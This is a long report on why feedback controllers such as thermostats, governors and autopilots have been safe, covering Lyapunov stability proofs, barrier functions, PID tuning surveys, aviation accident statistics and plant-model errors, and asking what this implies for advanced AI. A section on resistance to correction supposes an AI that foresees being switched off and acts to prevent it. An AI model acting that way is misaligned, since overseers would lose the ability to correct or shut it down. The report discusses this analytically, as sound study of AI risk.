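# Stability proofs and safety certification as explanations of why control systems have been safe

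## Feedback controllers, their safety record and four proposed explanations

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats do this for room temperature, governors for engine speed, and autopilots for an aircraft's height, heading and speed. These devices pursue a goal for hours or years with little human attention, and they seldom hurt anyone. Whether that record is evidence about advanced AI depends on why controllers have been safe. One explanation is that their safety comes from mathematical proofs of stability, accurate models of the machine under control, limits on what the controller can physically do, and certification.

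### How a feedback loop works

A thermostat with a target of 20 °C switches the boiler on when its sensor reads 19.5 °C and off when the reading climbs to 20.5 °C. The house then cools until the cycle starts again. The controller is the part that compares the reading with these thresholds and determines whether the boiler should be on. The plant is the engineers' word for whatever machine or process a controller acts on, which here is the house with its heating. The boiler's switch is the actuator, which turns the controller's output into a physical effect. The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will behave. For the house, the state has to include the temperature of the radiators as well as the air, because hot radiators keep warming the room after the boiler stops.

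An autopilot holding an aircraft at 35,000 feet works the same way, with finer corrections. The aircraft is the plant, and its state includes height, airspeed, the angle of the nose and how fast that angle is changing. The actuators move the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that tip the nose up or down. If a gust leaves the aircraft 100 feet low, the controller raises the nose a little, then reduces the correction as the aircraft nears 35,000 feet.

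A controller can make an error worse if its corrections are too large. Suppose that at each step it subtracts k times the error, so that an error e becomes (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With k = 2.5, the same error becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, because each correction is towards the target but overshoots it by more than the last. Engineers call the first loop stable and the second unstable.

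### In what sense controllers have goals

The classic account of purpose in machines is Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* proposes studying any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs alone. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event.

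Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think that every machine has a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards a final condition. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works. Their example of a machine with its own purpose is a torpedo that seeks its target. They then distinguished purposeful behaviour that depends on negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal steers the action. Thermostats and autopilots work this way.

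The definition is broad and requires no plan or inner picture of the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished behaviour that merely follows a source, as an amoeba does, from behaviour that extrapolates, as when a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and they noted that machines of both kinds already existed. They also described how a goal-seeking machine fails. A device that chases a moving light and overshoots receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again by more, and finally misses the light. They compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

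### The argument from controllers and the reply

Some arguments for AI risk start from goal pursuit itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) describes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that even a simple chess program is potentially dangerous because, given the right circumstances and means, it would pursue winning by whatever tactics worked, including harmful ones. The essay rejects this, arguing in part that present AI systems run classical algorithms and so are not goal-seeking at all. That objection is weak if "goal-seeking" is used in the sense Rosenblueth and colleagues gave it in 1943. They held that purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism, and a torpedo's guidance is as mechanical as any algorithm.

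Feedback controllers look like counterexamples to the premise that goal-directed systems tend to be dangerous. They pursue goals, people have built them in very large numbers, and they have rarely caused serious harm. This record is a reason to be less confident that advanced AI will be dangerous merely because it will have goals.

The reply attributes the safety record of controllers to other causes: engineers proved that the loops settle at their targets, had equations that predicted how the plant would respond, limited the actuators' power, and had the result assessed by outsiders under standards such as DO-178C (for airborne software) and IEC 61508 (for electronic safety systems in industry). A large language model acting as an agent has none of these safeguards, or much weaker versions of them, so the good record of autopilots is no guide to how it will behave.

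The reply depends on two claims. The first is that these safeguards caused the safety record, and the second is that AI does not have them and perhaps cannot. Either claim could be false, and each needs separate evidence.

Even if the causal claim failed, the argument from controllers would not automatically succeed, because it may use "goal-directed" in two senses. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a related argument for less concern about AI, which is that the goal-directedness favoured by economic pressure or training may not be the kind that implies a drive to control everything. The same distinction also makes the safety of thermostats less reassuring. A thermostat can switch a boiler on or off, but it cannot discover a third option. If it is harmless because its options are so limited, then neither the safeguards nor merely having a goal explains the safety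 record, and a system that searches widely for ways to reach its goal is a different case.

### Few accidents, or no resistance to correction

"Safe" can mean that a system causes few accidents, or that it does not resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. Accident statistics bear on the first meaning, but much of the concern about advanced AI is that a system might foresee being switched off, treat this as an obstacle to its goal and act to prevent it.

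A thermostat resists disturbances, as feedback controllers are designed to do. If someone opens a window, it increases the heating to hold the temperature. It does not resist an owner who lowers the target or cuts the power, because its sensor does not detect these actions and its actuator could not prevent them.

Aircraft are less simple, because the crew and the autopilot control the same machine. Unless designers make a push on the control column disconnect the autopilot, the autopilot counteracts the push as it would any other disturbance. At Nagoya in 1994, a copilot was pushing the nose down to land while the autopilot, in its mode for abandoning a landing, was trimming the nose up. The aircraft crashed, and 264 people died. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a less serious case. In August 2005, the pilot of a Boeing 777 that had left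 Perth received contradictory airspeed warnings, disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the separate automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. The pilot returned to Perth and landed safely.

The two cases are poor evidence that controllers resist correction in the sense that matters for AI, because neither machine represented the crew or was protecting its goal from them. They do show that designers have to build in deference to a human operator, and that designers sometimes overlook a situation where it is needed.

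### The accident record

Airliners have the best-documented record of any machines that depend on controllers. For 2025, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents, three of them fatal, in 33.1 million departures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) also counts three fatal accidents, in 35.2 million flights, or 0.09 per million. The airlines' association IATA counts more fatal accidents, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

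| Count for 2025 | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents | Air India crash of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 33.1 | 3 | left out |
| Airbus | 35.2 | 3 | left out |
| IATA | 38.7 | 8 | counted |

The Air India crash killed 260 people. Both manufacturers left it out of their figures because investigators had not yet determined its cause. Including it would bring the rate Airbus reported to about 0.11 per million.

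The trend depends less on such choices. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, while departures rose by 22 per cent. Airways' *IATA 2025 Safety Report* gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025.

These rates cover aircraft, crews, airlines and air traffic control together. Ten of the 36 accidents on Boeing's list were tail strikes on landing, and several more were collisions on the ground. The only entry that mentions an autopilot involves a 787 whose altitude varied after the autopilot disconnected, seriously injuring one person. The figures are therefore consistent with autopilots rarely causing accidents, but they don't show how much autopilots contribute to safety. Autopilots were also in use long before flying became this safe. Airbus sorts jets into four generations,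 and even the first had early automatic flight systems. That generation's ten-year fatal accident rate was 2.45 per million flights at the end of its series, compared with 0.04 for the fourth generation now.

Fourth-generation aircraft use fly-by-wire, in which computers sit between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's moving surfaces. This allows flight envelope protection, software that blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range of speeds and angles. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits this protection with making fatal accidents from loss of control in flight 91 per cent rarer in this generation than in the third. The fourth generation had no such accidents in the last decade. Here the controller restrains the pilot, which is nearly the reverse of people keeping a dangerous machine in check.

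Airbus made this comparison and has an interest in the result, since its aircraft flew 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The comparison also places the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation. In that aircraft's two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down, so some of the worst recent harm from automatic control counts against the older group. Newer jets differ from older ones in many ways besides their software, and Airbus itself partly credits regulation, training and safety culture for safer flying.

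Outside aviation, the counts are older and based on less data. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie attempted a count in *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), covering medicine, the military, aviation, robots and automated plants. According to an outline of the paper by yabrielus (2018), MacKenzie admitted that the data were inadequate and concluded that design faults alone seldom caused the deaths. Usually several causes combined, many of them in the way people and computers worked together. MacKenzie also warned that believing computers are safe can make them dangerous, because it encourages people to be less careful.

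For *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) gathered 386,381 articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch". The news reported a death, an injury or a threat to someone's food or shelter from a software problem about once a month. This figure is not an upper or lower bound on harm from controllers, because most of the software controlled no machine and journalists miss many incidents.

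Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, pointed out that no government agency was responsible for recording fatal accidents that involved software. American regulators had logged 30,000 deaths from medical device failures over twenty years, but it was unclear how many involved software. For most controllers, it is therefore safer to say that few deaths are known than that few occurred. Records for AI are even newer. Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents and found cases ranging from robots to conversational agents, but called the findings tentative.

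### Three tests for an explanation

A safeguard can accompany a good safety record without having caused it. Three questions help to tell whether it did, and each applies to proofs, plant models, actuator limits and certification.

*Were controllers that lacked the factor safe?* For example, if many controllers ran without stability proofs and did little harm, then proofs were not necessary for safety, and the lack of proofs for AI is a poor reason to disregard the controllers' safety record. But safeguards overlap. A controller without a proof may have been safe because its actuator was weak, and a proof might have mattered in a system with a stronger actuator.

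*Did controllers that had the factor cause harm?* An Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 had an interlock to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. The software treated turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. In Jackson's simplified account, the aircraft aquaplaned on a wet runway and its wheels did not turn, so the software blocked reverse thrust when the crew needed it and the aircraft ran off the end. The program met its specification, but the specification was wrong. According to the National Academies, such requirements errors are by far the largest class of software problem, and bugs account for only a tiny proportion of failures. One accident cannot show that a safeguard is useless, since the safeguard may have prevented many others. The cause of the accident is more informative, because a safeguard that does not address the most common cause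 of failure can explain only part of a good safety record.

*What happened when the factor was removed and the rest stayed the same?* This question comes closest to an experiment, but evidence on it is the scarcest. Engineers rarely remove a safeguard from a working machine to see what happens, and generations of aircraft differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one factor. The nearest substitutes are cases where a new version of a machine did much the same job as its predecessor but dropped one of its protections.

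## Lyapunov stability proofs

A controller that overcorrects makes its errors grow, so engineers want to know before they switch it on whether its errors will die away. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a general method for determining this. People built controllers long before anyone could prove them stable, so history is a good test of whether such proofs explain why controllers have been safe.

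### Stability and the region of attraction

A pendulum has two equilibria, or states it stays in unless disturbed: hanging straight down and balancing upright. A nudge makes little difference to the hanging pendulum but topples the upright one. *Stability Verification* (Mitra, 2026) uses pendulums to illustrate two grades of stability.

An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances stay small. More exactly, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest meets this condition. After a light push it swings through a small angle indefinitely, and a lighter push gives a smaller swing.

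An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and the system converges to it from every starting state close enough to it. The frictionless pendulum fails this stricter condition because it never comes to rest. Friction makes the hanging position asymptotically stable.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. For a pendulum with friction, it includes every state produced by a gentle push. It excludes some states produced by pushes that send the pendulum over the top, because the pendulum then settles a full turn away, which Mitra counts as a different equilibrium. Similarly, a proof that an autopilot is stable near level flight gives no assurance that it can recover an aircraft that turbulence has rolled onto its back.

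### How Lyapunov's theorem works

Solving the equations of motion would show where each trajectory goes, but this is largely impossible for nonlinear systems, as *Lyapunov's Method* (2022) points out, and too hard even for the pendulum. Lyapunov instead tracked a single number, such as energy. If a machine loses energy whenever it is away from rest, it must eventually come to rest, and we can prove this without knowing its path.

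A Lyapunov function, V, generalises energy. It assigns a number to each state and has to meet these conditions:

- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state.
- V never rises as the system moves. This makes the equilibrium stable.
- If V also falls at every state other than the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

If V falls everywhere and grows without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium, the region of attraction is the whole state space.

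The theorem doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because an engineer can calculate the rate of change of V at a state without knowing how the system got there or where it will go next. For a state made up of two numbers, x and y, the chain rule gives V′ = (∂V/∂x)x′ + (∂V/∂y)y′, where a prime means a rate of change over time. The equations of motion give x′ and y′ at every state, which is enough to calculate V′ there. If V′ is negative at every state, V falls along every trajectory, because a trajectory is a sequence of states.

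The proof of stability starts with any distance ε and a level c low enough that the states around the equilibrium with V at or below c all lie within ε of it. A system that starts among these states cannot leave them, because V would have to rise above c. These states include every state within some smaller distance δ of the equilibrium, so a system that starts within δ stays within ε.

Mitra compares this with proving that a computer program stops. Suppose a program holds two whole numbers, x and y. While x is positive, each step subtracts 1 from x and adds 2 to y. Once x reaches zero, each step subtracts 1 from y. Although y rises at first, 3x + y falls by 1 at every step, so the program must stop.

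### A worked example

Suppose a controller has to bring a vehicle to a target point and hold it there. Let x be the vehicle's position relative to the target and y its velocity, so that x′ = y. The controller produces an acceleration y′ = −x − y. The −x term pulls the vehicle towards the target, and the −y term slows it down. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, with the vehicle at rest on the target.

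Energy, ½x² + ½y², is the natural first candidate for a Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is xy + y(−x − y) = −y², which is never positive, so the equilibrium is stable. But −y² is zero whenever the vehicle is momentarily still, even far from the target, so energy does not meet the condition for asymptotic stability. A slightly different function does:

V = 1.5x² + xy + y²

V is positive away from the equilibrium because it equals (y + x/2)² + 1.25x². Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only when x and y are zero.

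To find its rate of change, note that ∂V/∂x = 3x + y and ∂V/∂y = x + 2y. Then

V′ = (3x + y)y + (x + 2y)(−x − y)

= 3xy + y² − x² − 3xy − 2y²

= −(x² + y²)

This is negative at every state except the equilibrium, and V grows without limit as the distance from equilibrium increases. The vehicle therefore converges to the target from every starting position and velocity. V is never more than 1.81 times x² + y², so it at least halves every 1.26 units of time.

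These equations are simple enough to solve, which allows a check. If the vehicle starts at rest with x = 1, it moves as follows:

| Time | x | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.66 | −0.53 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.42 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The vehicle overshoots, and at time 4 it is further from the target than at time 3, yet V has continued to fall.

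Finding V took no guesswork because the system is linear, meaning its equations contain only multiples of x and y. Mitra describes a recipe for such systems in which the engineer picks the desired rate of change of V, here −(x² + y²), and solves for V's coefficients. The recipe works for every linear system that is asymptotically stable. Standard software can handle a few hundred state variables, but systems with more than a thousand need special structure. There is no general recipe for nonlinear systems, although researchers now train neural networks to suggest candidates. Failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that a system is unstable.

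### What a stability proof leaves out

Suppose the vehicle is a drone, x is its height in metres relative to a target half a metre above the ground, and time is in seconds. The drone starts at rest 5 metres above the target. Solving the equations shows that it would overshoot the target by 0.8 metres, so it hits the ground. The proof is correct, but it concerns where the drone ends up and does not rule out a dangerous state on the way.

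The target may also be wrong. If someone enters a target height below the top of a hill, a stable autopilot will fly the aircraft into the hill. Stability does not protect against a requirements error, and in some cases it makes the wrong result more certain.

A false measurement has a similar effect. Mitra introduces stability with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS function repeatedly pushed the nose down. A faulty sensor could set off MCAS by reporting that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. A proof that assumed a working sensor would not have covered this case, because MCAS was responding to a state the aircraft was not in.

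Autopilots also have several modes, and Mitra warns that switching between modes can make a system unstable even if each mode is stable by itself. Finally, the proof is about equations, so an error in the plant model can invalidate it.

### Barrier functions

The most important safety requirement for the drone is that it never reaches the ground. A Lyapunov function can sometimes prove this, because a system that starts with V below some level stays below it. In the example, V is at least 0.31 in every state where the drone touches the ground. If the drone starts at rest no more than 0.45 metres above its target, V starts below 0.31 and the drone can't hit the ground. This limit is very conservative, since solving the equations shows that the drone would be safe from as high as 3 metres above the target.

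An engineer can prove safety directly with a barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero at the safe states and negative at the dangerous ones. The engineer shows that, throughout the safe states, h′ is never less than −ah for some positive constant a. This means h may fall, but its maximum rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does. If the system starts safe, h is always at least h(0)e^(−at), where h(0) is its starting value, so the system never becomes unsafe. As with Lyapunov's method, the engineer doesn't have to solve the equations of motion.

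For a drone that can change its vertical speed almost instantly, h can be its height above the ground in metres. With a = 1, the condition limits how fast the drone may descend, to 5 metres per second at a height of 5 metres and 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre. Software can enforce this limit on any controller by overriding only the commands that would break it.

A barrier function does not show that the drone will ever reach its target, since hovering at 5 metres forever satisfies the condition. Engineers who want that guarantee have to prove it as well. They also have to decide which states are dangerous, so barrier functions are still subject to requirements errors. For example, a function that kept the drone off the ground would not keep it away from a power line that nobody had listed as a danger.

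### Governors and autopilots before stability theory

The centrifugal governor controls an engine's speed with balls that spin on a shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. James Watt adapted the device to steam engines by 1788, and Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, cite an estimate that England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868. In that year, after governors had been regulating steam engines for about 80 years, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published his analysis of when they are stable.

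Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes one earlier analysis, in which the astronomer George Airy showed in 1840 that a governor for keeping a telescope pointed at a star could become unstable. But even at the end of the century, few engineers analysed how the governors they built behaved over time.

Many governors had a stability problem called "hunting", in which the engine's speed kept swinging above and below the target. Some makers added a mechanism that responded to the accumulated error, so that the engine would return exactly to its target speed, but Bissell notes that designs meant to do this were often unstable.

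Maxwell showed that stability depends on the roots of an equation, and he found the exact condition for equations up to the third degree. A designer can use such a condition to choose controller settings. In the worked example, if the controller also pushes back by k times the accumulated error, the system's equation becomes s³ + s² + s + k = 0, and the system is stable only if k is between 0 and 1. Maxwell could not solve the problem for higher degrees and hoped it would "obtain the attention of mathematicians" (quoted in the lecture slides *Feedback Control*). Edward Routh published a general solution in 1877, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one in 1895.

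Autopilots followed a similar course. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated one in Paris in 1914, flying with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked on the wing. The historian Stuart Bennett, whom Bissell quotes, attributes part of the design to the Sperrys' intuition about how the system behaved rather than to theory. By the mid-1930s several airlines were using Sperry autopilots on long flights. Researchers had worked out much of the theory of aircraft stability by 1911, but Åström and Kumar report that it had no effect on practical autopilot design until the mid-1950s. Lyapunov's approach was little known outside Russia until after the Second World War.

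This history shows that controllers could work well enough without proofs to be widely adopted. It is weaker evidence that they were safe, because sales figures don't measure accidents and flying in the 1930s was far more dangerous than it is now. With governors, an attendant could also catch hunting without any mathematics, by hearing the engine speed up and slow down, and then shut off the steam.

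### PID control

Most controllers in industry today use a method called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller calculates the error e, which is the target minus the measurement, and adds three terms. Hägglund and Guzmán (2024), in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, write the output u as

u = K(e + (1/Tᵢ)∫e dt + T_d de/dt)

In a house with adjustable heating, the proportional term supplies more heat the further the temperature is below its target. Used alone, it leaves the house slightly cold in winter, because it supplies no heat when the error is zero. The integral term adds up past errors and increases the heat until the remaining error disappears. The derivative term reduces the heat when the temperature rises quickly, which limits overshoot. The controller in the worked example used only proportional and derivative terms.

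Tuning a PID controller means choosing K, Tᵢ and T_d. Nicolas Minorsky analysed this type of controller mathematically in 1922 for steering ships, but his work had little influence at the time. Manufacturers of industrial controllers arrived at much the same design by tinkering. In an interview that Åström and Kumar quote, the engineer John Ziegler recalled that someone at the Taylor Instrument Company had accidentally restricted an air line in a controller and noticed an odd kick in its output. His colleagues tried the controller on machines that shredded rayon, and it held the temperature perfectly.

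In 1942 Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published rules for tuning by experiment. In the best-known version, which needs no plant model or proof, the engineer turns off the integral and derivative terms and raises K until the plant oscillates steadily. That value, K_u, marks the edge of stability. The engineer then sets K to 0.6K_u, Tᵢ to half the period of the oscillation and T_d to an eighth of it.

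### What surveys of industrial loops found

Desborough and Miller (2002), in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, report a survey by the automation company Honeywell of 11,600 controllers at 18 refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. The median site used PID for more than 97 per cent of its controllers. They estimated that the continuous process industries had about three million controllers, with one engineer typically responsible for 200 to 400.

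Desborough and Miller estimated that far less than 1 per cent of controlled processes had a plant model. A model of one input and one output cost $250 to $1,000 in engineering time. A Lyapunov proof requires a model, so very few of the controllers of these processes can have had a proof of their own.

More recently, Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, surveyed the 77 members of an industry committee at the International Federation of Automatic Control about the influence of different methods. Of the 66 who answered, 91 per cent said that PID had had a high impact in practice, compared with 26 per cent for robust control, which aims to keep a system stable despite errors in its model, 21 per cent for nonlinear control and 18 per cent for adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own settings. These last three fields rely heavily on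 stability theory. The survey measured opinion rather than use, but Samad and colleagues report similar results from an earlier survey that Samad published in 2017.

Many of the loops worked badly. W. L. Bialkowski, a consultant to paper mills, wrote in *Recent Experiences with Advanced Control Aimed at Optimizing Product Uniformity* (1991) that most controllers in the industry still had their default settings and had never been tuned. Most practitioners relied on feel and experience rather than the mathematics of control. Studies by EnTech, Bialkowski's firm, found that nearly 80 per cent of loops in paper mills made the process more variable, according to Pulp and Paper Canada. Desborough and Miller cite a 1993 paper by Bialkowski and one by David Ender for the estimate that only about a third of industrial controllers performed acceptably.

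They found the same proportion in their own data, grading 16 per cent of 26,000 PID controllers excellent and 16 per cent acceptable. In *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, Nash (2020) compared Ender's figures with newer data from 116 plants and found a marked improvement.

| | Ender (1993) | Desborough and Miller | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Hundreds of plants | 26,000 controllers | 116 plants |
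| Not under normal automatic control | Over 30% | 36% | 14% most of the time, 5% occasionally |
| Badly tuned or performing badly | 65% | 10% poor, 22% fair | 20% in need of tuning, 25% fair |

The columns use different definitions. Desborough and Miller counted a loop as out of action if it was in manual mode or stuck at a limit for more than 30 per cent of the sample, and some of those loops were meant to be off. Nash calls Ender's observations anecdotal, but Nash's own sample came from customers of the loop-monitoring company Nash runs, and those plants may take more care than most.

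The surveys measured product quality and efficiency, so a "poor" loop is not necessarily dangerous. It may be sluggish or oscillate within limits that the plant tolerates. The figures do show that industry ran millions of controllers without individual proofs and often without careful tuning. If safety had required individual proofs, this should have caused widespread disasters, and there is no sign that it did. Process plants did have serious accidents. Desborough and Miller cite losses of more than $40 billion in the petrochemical industry from incidents in which abnormal conditions set off floods of alarms, but they don't attribute these losses to unstable loops.

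People made up for some of the controllers' weaknesses. Nash reports that operators tend to switch critical or dangerous loops to manual when the loops run close to a limit, and that many say they feel safer in control. The safety record of industrial controllers therefore partly reflects people taking over at the riskiest moments.

### Accidents that a stability proof would not have prevented

The accidents described earlier suggest that instability is not the main danger. At Warsaw, the interlock followed a specification that was wrong. At Nagoya, the copilot and the autopilot pushed against each other, which a proof about the autopilot alone would not have covered. The National Academies' finding that requirements errors are the largest class of software problem is consistent with this.

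Instability may rarely cause accidents because engineers look for it and remove it, which would support stability analysis. The National Academies found requirements errors to be the most common software problem, and the rarity of accidents from those errors would still need another explanation.

### Safety margins from theory

Defenders of the proof explanation can reply that stability theory protected even controllers that nobody had individually proved stable. An engineer who follows a tuning rule may benefit from the theory, just as a builder who follows a table of beam sizes benefits from structural mechanics without doing the calculations.

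The clearest example of such protection is the gain margin, the factor by which a loop's response can increase before the loop becomes unstable. In the loop from the start of this report, which subtracts k times the error at each step, errors shrink if k is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5 the gain margin is 4, so the plant could respond almost four times as strongly as the designer expected and the loop would still be stable. A related measure, the phase margin, is how much additional lag the loop can tolerate.

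These margins came from telephone engineering. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs invented an amplifier that used feedback to reduce distortion, but such amplifiers often began to "sing", or oscillate. Black's colleague Harry Nyquist published a test for whether an amplifier would do this in 1932, and Hendrik Bode later developed the idea of margins from it. Bissell points out that Nyquist's test works on measurements of the loop, without a mathematical model. It can therefore establish stability for many plants that have no model from which to build a Lyapunov function.

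The telephone network also comes close to a case where engineers added one safeguard and kept the rest. They had feedback amplifiers before they had the theory, which then helped them build long-distance lines with many amplifiers in a row. Electric power is similar. Åström and Kumar write that engineers at first developed governors mostly empirically, but that the electrical industry needed a more systematic approach, and that designers of turbine controls used stability analysis widely. The historians describe the benefit in both industries as reliable operation, and it is unknown how many injuries the theory prevented.

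Tuning rules give ordinary factories some of this protection. For a purely proportional controller, Ziegler and Nichols advised setting K to half the value at which the loop starts to oscillate, which gives a gain margin of exactly 2. Nichols used an early mechanical computer at MIT to develop the rules, so they drew on calculation as well as experience. Later researchers derived further rules from theory. For many plants, PID with sensible margins is close to the best available controller. Hägglund and Guzmán cite a comparison on 124 simulated industrial processes in which far more complex controllers, held to the same robustness limits, never reduced the error measure by more than 50 per cent relative to PID.

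The reply is strongest for aircraft. Samad and colleagues note that airliners still fly with PID loops whose settings change with flight conditions, partly because certifying anything newer would take so long. But engineers use advanced control theory extensively when they design and check those loops, so it would be misleading to count the airliner's autopilot as an "unproved PID controller".

The reply only partly works for industrial plants. American companies bought about 75,000 process controllers between 1925 and 1935, before the Ziegler–Nichols rules, and Åström and Kumar say that engineering insight drove the controllers' development more than theory did. Rules cannot have protected the loops in paper mills that nobody ever tuned, unless the manufacturers' default settings happened to be cautious. Margins also shrink with time. *Beyond Retuning* (2026) describes how loops tuned when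 a mill opened deteriorate as parts wear and conditions change.

Operators of these plants could instead learn by trial. If a loop oscillated, they could switch it to manual and try again, usually losing only some spoiled paper. Modern high-performance fighters do not allow this. Their designers make them unstable so that they can turn quickly, and a fighter with badly chosen controller settings may crash before anyone can correct them. The lack of a stability proof for an AI system is therefore a weak reason to set aside the record of controllers if people can see the system's failures and correct them with little loss, but a much stronger one if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

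## Known plant models

If a plant model's equations describe the plant inaccurately, the real system can be unstable even when the stability proof contains no mistakes. This hardly matters for a house, because a thermostat works well without any equations, but it mattered a great deal for some aircraft and at least one reactor.

### Where plant models come from

Some models come from physics. A house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so an engineer who knows the insulation, the heat capacity and the boiler's output can write an equation for the indoor temperature. Newton's laws give equations for an aircraft's motion, but they require the forces of the air on the wings and tail, which are hard to calculate. Engineers therefore measure these forces on a scale model in a wind tunnel. Then, in flight tests, they move the controls, record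 the aircraft's response and adjust the coefficients in the equations until the equations reproduce that response.

Boslaugh explains in *The X-15 Project* that the X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, flew partly for this purpose. In *Stability and Control Derivative Characteristics of the X-15 Airplane*, Walker and Wolowicz found that flight measurements up to nearly six times the speed of sound mostly agreed with wind-tunnel tests and theory. They also found that the aircraft was less stable and harder to control in roll and yaw at moderate angles of attack.

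In factories, engineers often fit a model to test data instead of deriving it from physics. For example, they open a valve by 5 per cent, record the temperature and fit a curve with three numbers: how far the temperature eventually moves, how long it takes to start moving and how quickly it then settles. Such a model is reliable only near the conditions of the test.

Every model leaves something out. An engineer modelling an aircraft may treat the fuselage as rigid, although it bends, or assume that the tail surfaces move as soon as the controller commands them. The omitted effects are called unmodelled dynamics.

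### A correct proof about the wrong plant

Suppose a plant obeys x′ = ax + u, where x is the error, u is the controller's output and a is a number that engineers must measure. If a is positive, the plant is unstable because uncorrected errors grow. The engineers measure a = 1 and choose the controller u = −2x.

The system then becomes x′ = −x. The Lyapunov function V = x² changes at the rate V′ = 2xx′ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so every error shrinks toward zero. But if the true value of a is 2.5, the same controller gives x′ = 0.5x, and V rises. An error of 1 grows to 7.4 by time 4, although the model predicts that it will shrink to 0.02.

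A more careful proof can cover a range of plants. For any a, V′ = 2(a − 2)x², so the controller works whenever a is below 2. The engineers therefore need to know only an upper limit on a. They could also choose a stronger controller, u = −10x, which works for every a below 10.

But strong corrections are riskier if they arrive late. When a = 1, the loop with u = −2x remains stable if its corrections are up to 0.60 time units late. With u = −10x, the limit is 0.15. A designer who uses the stronger controller needs to know less about a but more about the delay.

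### Margins as allowances for model error

The gain and phase margins from the previous section allow for errors in how strongly and how late the plant responds. For an unstable plant, the gain margin has a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a correction that is too weak cannot stop the plant from diverging. With a = 1, u = −2x and a delay of 0.2, the loop is stable if the plant responds between 0.5 and 3.6 times as strongly as the model predicts.

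Engineers state the phase margin as an angle, where 360° is a full cycle of oscillation. Without the delay, the loop in the example has a phase margin of 60°, which is equivalent to the 0.60 units of time. The Honeywell engineer Stein writes in *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, that standard military specifications for flight control require a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin of 2.

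These figures cover one error at a time, but a real plant may respond both more strongly and more slowly than expected. They also describe linear loops, in which no actuator reaches a limit.

### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

From the late 1950s, engineers used computers to calculate "optimal" controllers, which minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. These controllers have generous stability margins if they can measure every state variable. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, the phase margin is 60° and the system stays stable as long as the plant responds at least half as strongly as expected.

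Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so designers add a Kalman filter, which runs the plant model alongside the plant and corrects the model's estimate of the state using the available measurements. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margins are guaranteed once the controller relies on these estimates.

Doyle proved this with a plant that has two state variables, one input and one sensor. The designer chooses a weight q for errors and a figure σ for the strength of random disturbances. The resulting controller is optimal for the plant in the model, but the loop becomes unstable if the real plant responds more strongly than the model predicts by a fraction greater than 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q). An excess of 6 per cent is enough if q and σ are both 1, and 0.1 per cent is enough if both are 1,000.

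Not every optimal controller is fragile, but Doyle concluded that designers have to check each design's margins. He suggested that designing the filter for additional, fictitious noise might improve them. Bernhardsson and Åström note that engineers used the method for spacecraft and aircraft, for which good models are often available.

### Adaptive controllers and small unmodelled lags

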